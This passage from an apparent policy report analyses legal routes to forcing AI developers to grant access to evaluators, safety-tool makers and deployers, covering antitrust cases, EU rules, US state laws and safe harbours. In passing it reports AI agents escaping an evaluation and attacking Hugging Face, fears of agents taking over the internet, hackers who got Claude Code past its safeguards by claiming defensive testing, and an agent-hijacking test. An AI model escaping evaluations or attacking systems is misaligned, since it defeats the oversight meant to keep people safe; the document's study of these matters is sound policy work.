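A deployer such as Windsurf would probably fail on the first two requirements. Anthropic had about 40% of the business market for models at the end of 2025, and American courts seldom find monopoly power when a company's share is below half. Windsurf could also offer its users Gemini instead of Claude. It might argue that access to Claude is a separate market, but courts rarely accept that a single brand is a market.

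That argument makes more sense for an evaluator, because testing Gemini is no substitute for testing Claude and nobody outside Anthropic can build another Claude. Access is also feasible, since METR has already spent eleven weeks working at the company. But the evaluator fails the third part of the test because it is not a competitor. American law also requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost something through reduced competition, and being unable to warn the public about a model is not that kind of loss.

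The Supreme Court made all such claims harder to win in *Trinko* (2004), which arose from the lost orders in New York. A law firm that bought its local telephone service from AT&T had sued Verizon, formerly Bell Atlantic. The Court ruled for Verizon, reasoning that forced sharing can discourage investment and that judges are badly placed to set prices and terms. It also noted that it had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine, and it neither adopted nor rejected it.

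*Trinko* left room for claims against a firm that ends voluntary, profitable dealings with a competitor. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that owner tickets even at full price. The Court took this as a sign that the larger company was giving up revenue to hurt a rival. Verizon, by contrast, had never chosen to lease the disputed parts of its network.

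Windsurf's case looks more like *Aspen*, since Windsurf was a paying customer and wanted to remain one. But Anthropic said it was short of computing power, and if it could sell the same capacity to someone else, it gave up no profit by dropping Windsurf. An evaluator who wants a model's activations is closer to the plaintiff in *Trinko*, because developers do not sell activations to anyone.

*Trinko* also matters for new AI laws, because the Court saw less need for antitrust where a regulator could already order access. If Congress gave an agency the power to order access to models, and the agency used it as rarely as rail regulators used reciprocal switching, deployers could end up worse off. A clause preserving antitrust claims might not prevent this. The 1996 telecommunications law had one, and the Court still refused to extend antitrust liability to Verizon's conduct.

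### From newspaper delivery to Android Auto

In the leading European case on refusal to supply, Oscar Bronner, who published a small Austrian daily, wanted to use the home-delivery network of Mediaprint, a much larger newspaper publisher. In 1998 the EU's Court of Justice held that Mediaprint would have to grant access only if three conditions were met. A refusal had to be likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner in the newspaper market, Mediaprint had to lack an objective justification, and the network had to be indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The network was not indispensable, because Bronner could sell papers by post and in shops. He would also have had to show that a second delivery network would be uneconomic even for a publisher of Mediaprint's size, not just for a paper as small as his.

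Few deployers could meet that standard as long as several developers sell good models. For an evaluator, access to Claude is indispensable for testing Claude, but Anthropic does not compete with METR to sell evaluations of Claude. If Anthropic hires Accenture and turns away another auditor, it is a customer choosing between suppliers, which competition law usually permits.

The Android Auto judgment of February 2025 relaxed the rule for some digital platforms. Android Auto shows a phone's apps on a car's screen. Enel X, an Italian company, had an app for finding and booking charging points, and Google refused to make it work with Android Auto. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million in 2021, and Google appealed. The Court of Justice held that access need not be indispensable if the owner built the platform for other companies' use as well as its own. It can be enough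 that access would make the app more attractive to consumers.

The judgment also limits the grounds for refusing access. Google could refuse if connecting the app would in itself endanger the platform's integrity or security, or if it was technically impossible for some other reason. If the only obstacle is that the necessary software template does not exist yet, a dominant firm has to develop one within a reasonable time, and may charge an appropriate fee.

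This works fairly well for a maker of safety tools. Suppose a dominant developer lets other companies connect software to its agent platform but refuses an independent monitor that competes with its own. Under the judgment, the developer would have to show how the monitor would make the platform less secure, much as the FCC's staff eventually asked AT&T how the Carterfone would damage the network. The developer might instead object that the monitor's maker would copy the model's reasoning, but it is unclear whether a court would accept that as a security ground.

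All of this applies only to dominant firms. EU courts normally presume dominance when a firm has held at least half of a market for some time, and they rarely find it below 40%. At Anthropic's share, a finding of dominance would be possible but hard to win.

Some lawyers think European courts should be reluctant to make developers open their models to others. In *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* (2024), Zapata Sevilla argued for a strict standard so that large technology companies would keep investing in a market that none of them had yet won. Zapata Sevilla expects access problems mainly with the most capable models that serve the general public, and only if one proprietary model becomes the standard. The paper sees no case for compulsory access where viable alternatives exist, including open models. The Android Auto judgment, six months later, supports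 a less strict standard, at least for platforms that their owners have opened to others. A developer that sells API access to almost anyone could struggle to argue that it built the API only for itself.

### The WhatsApp order

In June 2026, the European Commission used similar reasoning to order access for AI companies. Businesses can connect their own systems to WhatsApp through an API, for example to send order notifications. Makers of AI assistants had used the API too. Ribera (2026) recalled in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that people had been able to talk on WhatsApp to ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke.

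On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban other companies' general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's API, which left Meta AI as the only one on the app. A shop could still use AI to answer its own customers. According to *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, Meta argued that general-purpose chatbots were outside the API's purpose and would take substantial resources to support.

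The Commission opened an investigation in December. Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee in March 2026 and offered a month of free access in May. Neither offer satisfied the Commission. On 9 June, the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) announced that Meta had five working days to restore free access on the terms that applied before October.

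An interim order requires less proof than a final decision. The Commission had to show an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It found that Meta appeared to have been dominant in consumer messaging since at least January 2023, and that Meta had closed off infrastructure it had developed for other companies and previously opened to them. It also concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban. That is plausible because many people use AI assistants for free. At a hypothetical fee of five cents a reply, a user who got ten replies a day would cost an assistant's maker €15 a month.

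In its full decision, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order can last until June 2029. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties.

Meta said it would appeal. It called the order "regulatory overreach" that let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint has some merit, because the order gives the same free access to Luzia, which may have few other ways to reach Europeans, and to ChatGPT, which has its own app and hundreds of millions of users.

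The appeal could succeed. According to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*, the Commission had used this power in a competition case only once since 2004, against the chip company Broadcom in 2019. It had also issued an interim order against the data company IMS Health in 2001. According to Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, a court suspended that order within months because the legal reasoning was open to serious doubt and the harm was not irreparable, and the Commission later withdrew it.

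Steptoe, a law firm, points out that abuse is easier to prove when a company withdraws access than when it refuses access from the start. Yet the firm expects the final decision to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to competing assistants. Under the Android Auto judgment, the Commission may not need to prove indispensability if it can show that Meta built the API for other companies to use.

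The distinction between withdrawing access and never granting it discourages openness, because a developer that lets outsiders in takes on a legal risk that a more secretive one avoids. This could affect safety tools, since a dominant developer might hesitate to give an independent monitor experimental access to its model's reasoning if it could not withdraw that access later.

The order came almost eight months after Meta changed its terms. That is fast for competition law, but Windsurf had less than a week's notice before it lost most of its Claude capacity. The order also gives AI assistants access only to users, not to Meta's models, so it does not help an evaluator who wants to examine Meta AI.

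### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) also imposes duties on large platforms, without requiring proof of dominance or harm in each case. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies the Commission has designated because they control important routes between businesses and consumers. Meta is a gatekeeper, but Steptoe explains that none of the Act's listed duties fitted the WhatsApp dispute. For example, the duty to open messaging services benefits other messaging services rather than AI assistants.

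Access duties were easier to apply to Google's Android. On 16 July 2026, the Commission specified how Google must give competing AI assistants equal access to features of Android devices. Hausfeld reports that Google has until 1 August 2027 to carry out most of the measures. A competitor will be able to ask for access to a feature that Gemini uses. This is similar to BT's duty to treat its competitors equally.

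ICLE notes that the DMA covers AI that a gatekeeper builds into a designated service, but that a stand-alone AI application does not clearly belong to any of the listed types of service, no matter how large it becomes. The DMA therefore does little for deployers that depend on Claude or GPT.

### The Commission's own right to test models

The EU's AI Act lets public authorities examine a model because it may be dangerous, a power that competition law does not give them. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents do not show whether it complies with the Act. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

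Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a developer's model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but it does not let a developer refuse access on the grounds that the model is too dangerous to show to anyone.

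METR cannot invoke Article 92, but the Commission can appoint experts to carry out evaluations under it. They must have suitable expertise and be independent of AI developers. The developer would then have no say over who tests its model or what they look for, which would remove two of the main weaknesses of voluntary evaluation. However, the experts would report to the Commission, so the public might see only part of what they found.

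The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 92 is weakest for models that a developer keeps for its own use, because most of the Act's duties apply only when a developer places a model on the EU market.

Unlike METR, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation under the Act, and can ultimately restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

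### What developers promised in the code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

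Signatories to the code promise to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code also requires "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues tried to define with their three levels. They compare this requirement with AEF-1, an industry standard that requires enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. AEF-1's wording is no more precise, but it ties access to the question under study.

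After release, signatories are supposed to give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, where these exist. Signatories must also publish their criteria for judging applications. Evaluators can therefore apply without an invitation, but the developer decides who qualifies.

Under the code, signatories also promise not to train models on these evaluators' tests without permission. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The developer can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because the findings would make the risk worse. For tests of this kind,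 the developer has much less control over publication than a general right to approve an evaluator's report would give it.

If a developer refuses an evaluator access, the evaluator cannot sue under the code, but it can complain to the AI Office, which can consider a signatory's broken commitments when it enforces the Act.

### A procedure that researchers already use

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to giving outsiders their own right of access. Article 40 lets researchers obtain internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as effects on elections or children's health.

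A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses the project's funding, can protect the data and will publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the platform. The platform has 15 days to object, and can do so only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way of meeting the request, and the regulator decides.

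This procedure would suit AI evaluators well. The developer could raise a real security problem but could not decide the matter itself, and having to suggest an alternative would make a vague objection less useful. A developer could propose, for example, the supervised reading rooms or restricted APIs that Charnock and colleagues describe.

Article 40 is currently of limited use for testing models. It covers only services that the Commission has designated, and it provides access to data, while evaluators usually need to run the model. A researcher might use it to study how AI answers in Google Search affect what people read about an election, but probably not to find out whether Gemini could help someone make a weapon.

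The detailed rules for access to internal data took effect only in October 2025, so there is little experience with them. A separate part of Article 40 covers public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Vetted researchers who request internal data can expect at least as much resistance.

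### California, New York and Congress

American states have mostly required developers to disclose their practices, but not to give outside evaluators access. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though a developer can comply by reporting that it used none. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

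The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Goyal and colleagues point out that this requirement did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the most serious known incident of the year. The definition focuses on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and those agents had escaped from an evaluation.

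SB 53 protects AI developers' employees who work on serious safety risks if they report dangers to the authorities. METR's staff would probably not qualify while working inside Anthropic, since METR employs them. A law that relies on embedded evaluators would need to extend this protection to them.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The version that the legislature first passed would have counted some cases of a model acting without a user's request as reportable incidents, which might have covered the Hugging Face attack. The version agreed with the governor follows California's law more closely. Neither state gives evaluators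 a right to test a model.

Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of the leading developers. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is pending in the House of Representatives. If it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Any audit requirement would have to specify who chooses the auditors, so that developers could not pick lenient ones.

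### Protection for people who test without an invitation

Many researchers need no special access, because they can open an ordinary account and try to make a model misbehave. But this usually breaks the developer's terms, so they may lose the account or face a lawsuit.

Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. In a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. In a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. Because a researcher's prompts can look like a criminal's, they suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, and that suspended users should be able to appeal to someone independent.

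*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) also proposes a system for handling what researchers find: a standard form for reporting flaws, a programme at each developer to receive the reports, and a central body to pass them on. The central body matters because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only OpenAI may leave users of Claude and Gemini exposed.

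American law gives testers only partial protection. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing. It is also unclear whether a test for bias or bad medical advice counts as security research. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting generative AI research from the ban on circumventing digital locks. It concluded that the difficulties came mainly from companies' control of researchers' accounts, which copyright law could not fix.

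Safe harbours place little burden on developers because they require no new disclosures, and small developers could offer them as easily as Google. But they help only with black-box tests of released models. They would not have helped anyone study Mythos Preview in April 2026, when almost nobody could open an account.

### Proposals for equal treatment

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that rules set in advance would work better than antitrust lawsuits brought after harm has occurred. They draw on the law of networks, platforms and utilities, which has long required railways, telephone companies and power suppliers to serve customers without unfair discrimination. Their tools also include price regulation, compatibility rules, and a public option, meaning government-supplied computing or models. A public option could help evaluators with computing costs, but it would not give them access to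 other developers' closed models.

They also warn that waiting lets AI companies entrench themselves and gain the political influence to resist regulation later.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) turns the principle of non-discrimination into a draft law. Developers could not unreasonably discriminate between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. They would have to treat their own applications, and those they had invested in, the same way as everyone else's. They could not use a customer's confidential information to compete with it, or charge it for switching to another model. They could still sell faster or better service at a higher price, if the offer was open to all on reasonable terms.

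Ramzanali and Rajan say that this rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Anthropic could reply that a company about to join OpenAI was not in the same situation as other customers, and the draft does not define what counts as the same situation. Ramzanali and Rajan also answer the objection that no developer stays ahead for long. They argue that a company that leads for only a few months at a time could use each lead to favour its own applications, and that a few months may be enough to decide which applications survive in a fast-moving market.

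The draft's safety exception needs rewording. It is meant to let developers refuse access to prevent fraud and security risks, but it says that nothing in the law requires a developer to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this excuses developers from protecting anyone and does not permit them to refuse a suspicious customer. A court might correct the mistake, since the intention is clear, but a safety exception should not depend on that.

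The ban on bundling could also unintentionally cover safety filters that come switched on. Developers could not bundle a model with a product that is "not required" to provide it, and the model runs without a filter. Applying the ban to filters would help independent filter makers but leave many deployers without a filter. An exception for safety features that customers can replace would avoid this.

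It is uncertain which companies the draft law would cover. The paper defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, but the draft law leaves out both features. As worded, it would cover a simple spam filter, and it sets no minimum size for developers. The draft also doesn't settle who would enforce the law, suggesting the FTC, the FCC or a new agency, possibly with lawsuits by states and private parties.

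Besanson would regulate fewer companies. The rules would apply only to a provider that many other businesses depend on, that competes with those businesses, that customers would find hard to leave, and that has been shown to discriminate. By Besanson's figures, Google and OpenAI qualify, while Microsoft and Anthropic's coding business need only monitoring. Those figures contain errors, so a regulator would have to measure discrimination before designating any company.

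Designated providers would publish the response times, error rates and usage limits for their own applications and for API customers. They would have to report response times for the slowest 1% of requests as well as the typical response time. Slow requests matter for agents because agents make many requests in a row. If one request in a hundred is very slow, an agent that makes 50 has about a 40% chance of hitting at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), even if the typical response time is acceptable.

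Besanson would tolerate a small quality gap because no measurement is exact and because firms should still gain something from investing in their own products. Each provider would also have to record how its assistant chooses between the provider's own tools and other companies', and could not punish customers for using several suppliers. Restricted models would have to meet the three conditions that Besanson applied to Glasswing.

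Equal treatment rules help evaluators much less, because a developer that shows no customer its model's activations can refuse them to an evaluator too. A badly drafted rule could even obstruct evaluation. The Vanderbilt draft forbids any "undue or unreasonable preference" for a particular person, and an evaluator that lost a place inside Anthropic to METR might claim that METR's free tokens and special access are such a preference. A court would probably find them reasonable, but exempting safety evaluation would be simpler.

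ICLE doubts that new competition rules are needed. European authorities have already dealt with companies that tied a media player to Windows, search to Android and classified advertising to Facebook, and ICLE sees the dispute over Meta AI as a similar case. It argues that regulators may mistake a temporary lead for lasting power, since new AI companies keep entering the market and raising money. It adds that rules written now could lock in current products and business models.

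The WhatsApp order gives this argument some support, since the Commission acted within months under a treaty article that is decades old. But the case was unusually clear because a company with a dominant product publicly banned its competitors. Competition law would be much slower to deal with a supplier that quietly gave rivals a worse service. And however flexible competition law is, it protects competition, so evaluators would still need a separate law.

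The table compares the main rules and proposals as they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Who can demand access | To what, and on what terms | When the firm may refuse | Who enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US antitrust law | Competitors of a monopolist | Whatever a court orders | Usually, unless it has ended profitable dealings to harm a rival | Courts, after private or government lawsuits | In force, but narrow since 2004 |
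| EU competition law | Mainly competitors of a dominant firm | Essential inputs, or platforms built for others to use; a fair fee may be allowed | Danger to security or integrity, technical impossibility, or another objective reason | Commission, national authorities and courts | In force; broader since 2025 |
| WhatsApp order | Makers of general-purpose AI assistants | WhatsApp's business API, free, on the terms before October 2025 | Only as those earlier terms allow | Commission | Issued June 2026, for up to three years |
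| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Commission, which may appoint experts | The model, through an API or other means, including source code | No exception for dangerous models | Commission | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators can apply, but the developer chooses | "Appropriate" access before release; free access afterwards | Model similar to one already shown to be safe; no qualified evaluator | AI Office, through the AI Act | Voluntary |
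| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers approved by a regulator | Data from very large platforms and search engines | No data, or serious risk to security or secrets; must offer an alternative | National regulators and Commission | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Published plans and reports only | Does not arise | State attorney general | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | Published plans and reports only | Does not arise | State authorities | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
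| AI neutrality | Customers | The same service as similar customers | Foreign adversaries, legal duties and, if redrafted, misuse | Undecided | Proposal |
| Besanson's equal-service rules | Customers of designated providers | Nearly the same quality as the provider's own applications | Abuse, or a safety restriction that meets three conditions | A regulator | Proposal |

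## Would access duties make AI safer?

An access duty makes AI safer if the benefit of outsiders finding more faults outweighs the harm from more leaks and misuse. The balance varies because outsiders need different things. Evaluators need deep access for a few weeks and want to publish what they learn. Makers of safety tools need a narrow connection that lasts for years. Deployers put a model in front of new users the developer may know nothing about.

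### Evaluators

Outside testers can find faults that a developer's own staff missed. In 2025, OpenAI let a US government testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers combined ordinary software flaws with an attack on the model and took control of the agent's session in about half their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

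OpenAI had agreed to that test, so it is evidence that access helps, but not that requiring access would. A duty would matter for evaluators whom developers turn away, and nobody can count the faults those evaluators would have found.

A better argument for an access duty is that it would limit developers' ability to select favourable evaluations. Suppose 60% of evaluators would fail an unsafe model. One chosen at random would pass it 40% of the time, but a developer that could approach three and publish only the most favourable report would get a pass 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). If the developer has to admit every qualified evaluator and can't veto their reports, a favourable report is stronger evidence that the model is safe.

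Self-appointed evaluators can be biased too, for example towards alarming results that attract donations. Brundage and colleagues would give developers a formal chance to correct factual errors, but no undue influence over the conclusions. They would also create a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. It could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation.

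The main drawback of giving evaluators access is the risk of leaks. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of an older Mistral model. In both cases the outsiders had the weights on their own machines, and evaluators rarely need that kind of access. If the tests run on the developer's servers, an evaluator can't leak the weights this way, but could still reveal a training method or a working jailbreak.

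Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors on site, or having an AI model summarise it. An evaluator who relied on a summary would have to trust the model that wrote it, which might be the developer's own, and would need to check the summary against some of the originals.

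### How many evaluators are enough?

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model has one serious flaw, and finding it is worth 100. Each evaluator finds it with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and leaks something costing 300 with probability 0.01. Every evaluator therefore adds an expected cost of 3. The first adds an expected benefit of 20, and later ones add less because someone may already have found the flaw:

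Benefit of the nth evaluator = 100 × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

The ninth evaluator adds a benefit of 3.4, slightly more than the cost of 3, but the tenth adds only 2.7, so the best number is nine. Together, nine evaluators have an 87% chance of finding the flaw, and the net benefit is about 60.

If the leak probability rises to 0.05, each evaluator adds an expected harm of 15. The second evaluator adds a benefit of 16, but the third adds only 12.8, so the best number falls to two. A duty to admit nine such evaluators would do a net harm of about 48. These results assume that every leak does another 300 of harm. If only the first leak did any harm, the best numbers would still be nine at the lower leak probability and two at this one.

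| Evaluators | Chance that each finds the flaw | Chance that each leaks | Best number | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent methods | 0.20 | 0.01 | 9 | 60 |
| Careless with secrets | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2 | 6 |
| Shared methods | 0.20 | 0.01 | 3 | 26 |
| At a secure testing site | 0.15 | 0.002 | 20 | 84 |

Extra evaluators help less when they all use the same methods. The table assumes that these methods have a 40% chance of being able to reveal the flaw, and that if they can, each evaluator has a 50% chance of finding it. One evaluator therefore has a 20% chance of finding the flaw. If the first finds nothing, the others are more likely to fail too, so each extra evaluator adds half as much to the chance of detection as the one before: 10 percentage points, then 5, then 2.5. The combined chance can't exceed 40%, however many evaluators the developer admits. A regulator would do better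 to add one evaluator with a different method or deeper access, since Goyal and colleagues found that some deception can't be detected from a model's answers alone.

At a secure testing site, evaluators use locked-down machines and can't take data away. The table is based on the assumption that this slows them down, so each has only a 15% chance of finding the flaw, but cuts the leak probability to 0.002. The result is still much better, and the site would be worth building if it cost less than about 24.

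Developers may admit too few evaluators if left to choose. Suppose the developer receives a fifth of the benefit of finding the flaw, and its users and the public receive the rest, but the developer bears all the harm from a leak. The first evaluator is then worth 4 to the developer, the second 3.2 and the third 2.56, so it stops at two when nine would be best overall. This gap is the economic argument for an access duty. The argument is weaker if leaks mostly hurt other people, as stolen weights might, because the developer would then have too little reason to prevent them.

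### Makers of safety tools

A deployer's own filter usually sees only text the deployer already has, so letting deployers install one reveals little about the model. It also gives them another chance to stop an attack that gets past the built-in filter. As with evaluators, the benefit is larger if the two filters work differently.

Tools that need signals from inside the model carry more risk. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used information about word probabilities to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. This layer converts a model's internal values into scores for possible next words. The attack revealed only this small part of the model, but OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

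A regulator could require developers to provide rounded probabilities instead of exact ones. A tool that flags doubtful answers has to distinguish a probability of 98% from one of 35%, but it doesn't need the sixth decimal place. Rounding would make copying the model more expensive without making the tool much worse. It can't protect the model's written reasoning, so a monitor that reads that reasoning should run on the developer's servers.

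A tool can also leak customers' data. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen the names and email addresses of some of its API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. The attacker got no conversations, but a monitor that reads every conversation would be a more tempting target. Limits on what any tool may store, including the developer's own tools, would reduce this risk.

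With limits like these, an access duty would probably make AI safer, because customers could add protection without the developer giving up much. But no known study has compared deployers that use independent tools with similar deployers that don't.

### Deployers

A duty to supply deployers can do less for safety. Deployers notice rare faults and can switch suppliers, but they mainly want to sell a product. Each new deployer also gives criminals and competitors another way to reach the model.

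Competitors can train their own models on another model's replies. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gives Alpaca as an early example. Stanford researchers built Alpaca in 2023 for less than $600 by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. Later that year, researchers found that such copies imitated ChatGPT's style much better than its abilities. The technique has since improved. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek made small models much better at mathematics by training them on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own reasoning model.

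Developers already face this problem without an access duty. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, after falsely telling the model that it was helping a security company with defensive tests.

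If a model is already on general sale, a duty to supply it would add few dangerous users. The greater risk is that developers would hesitate to cut off a suspicious customer if they might have to justify the decision later. A duty to supply a restricted model would be much more dangerous. If developers had been required to supply every deployer with Mythos Preview in April 2026, criminals could have gained access to it before software maintainers had fixed the flaws it found. An exception for dangerous capabilities would avoid this but also remove much of what a deployer might gain. The case for supplying deployers therefore rests mainly on fair competition.

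### Who is responsible when something goes wrong

An access duty brings more companies into contact with a model, and each can blame another after a failure. A developer might say that an evaluator had approved the model, or that the law forced it to supply a deployer it distrusted. If a harmful reply gets past two companies' filters, each may say it relied on the other's.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that courts apportion responsibility according to fault, and that complying with an AI safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. Apportioning fault requires evidence of what each party saw, so developers and deployers would have to record which model version and filters handled a request, and whether anyone had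 switched off a safeguard.

Evaluators also need some legal protection, or they may avoid the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices, without leaving a gap in which nobody is liable. They also propose that audit findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, so that a developer could not defend a model it changed in June by citing an evaluation from March.

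### Would developers still pay for safety?

If a developer spends a year making a model safe and must then supply it to competitors at a regulated price, it keeps less of the return. Telephone companies made a similar objection to sharing new networks. The developer loses much less under a rule that requires only equal treatment, because it still sets its own price.

Admitting evaluators reduces that return only slightly, and could increase the reward for safety work by making it easier to tell true claims from false ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that responsible companies can start a "race to the top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. His evidence is his own experience at Anthropic, but OpenAI's quick promise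 to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators fits his account.

Amodei concedes that this works better for the leading company, and that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its competitors to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better practices. If even the best current practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the race to improve them doesn't make up for the race to build more powerful AI.

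### Does competition make developers less careful?

Some access duties would increase competition, which could make AI more or less safe. Vipra and Korinek warned that competitive pressure might lead developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. A more concentrated market might give its few producers more reason to prevent accidents, since they would bear more of the cost. But if most of the economy relied on one model, a single fault could cause damage in many places at once, and the model's owner might gain too much influence over regulators. Vipra and Korinek recommended regulating the most advanced developers much like public utilities, with safety standards and equal access rights.

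The EU's top competition enforcer thinks competition reduces AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. But the threat of losing customers does little to reduce the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon, because most of the victims would not be customers.

If all leading developers had to give evaluators access, the duty would delay them equally, so none would fall behind by being careful. A duty to supply rival developers could make AI less safe. If rivals can copy a model more quickly, its developer has less time to spend on safety before they catch up.

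### The September 2026 pledges

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm it, but he did not propose to stop training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

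His plan had three steps. Each company would host embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to hosting the evaluators.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction that evening but said the details needed work. None of these statements set a speed limit, a date or a penalty. Altman's one firm promise was to follow Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

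The former Trump official David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture". Berkowitz also reports the objection that China would catch up. Amodei accepted part of this objection, writing that the size of American companies' lead limits how far democracies can slow down. If so, copying is also a safety problem, because it shortens the lead that makes a slowdown possible.

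In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit that everyone follows would help keep the leader ahead, even if the leader's concern is sincere.

### The lawsuit and the exemption

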